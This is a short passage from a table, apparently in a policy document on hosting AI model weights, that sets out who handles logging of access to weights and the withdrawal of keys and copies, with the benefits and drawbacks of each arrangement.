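| Logging: recording access to weights | Host for its machines; developer for its key server | Two separate records make hidden access harder | A host under orders may have to withhold its record; logs of prompts increase exposure |
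| Withdrawal: revoking keys and removing weights | Developer decides; host deletes its copies | The developer can react to a new owner, law or threat | Customers lose service, payments may continue, and the law may require the host to preserve a copy |
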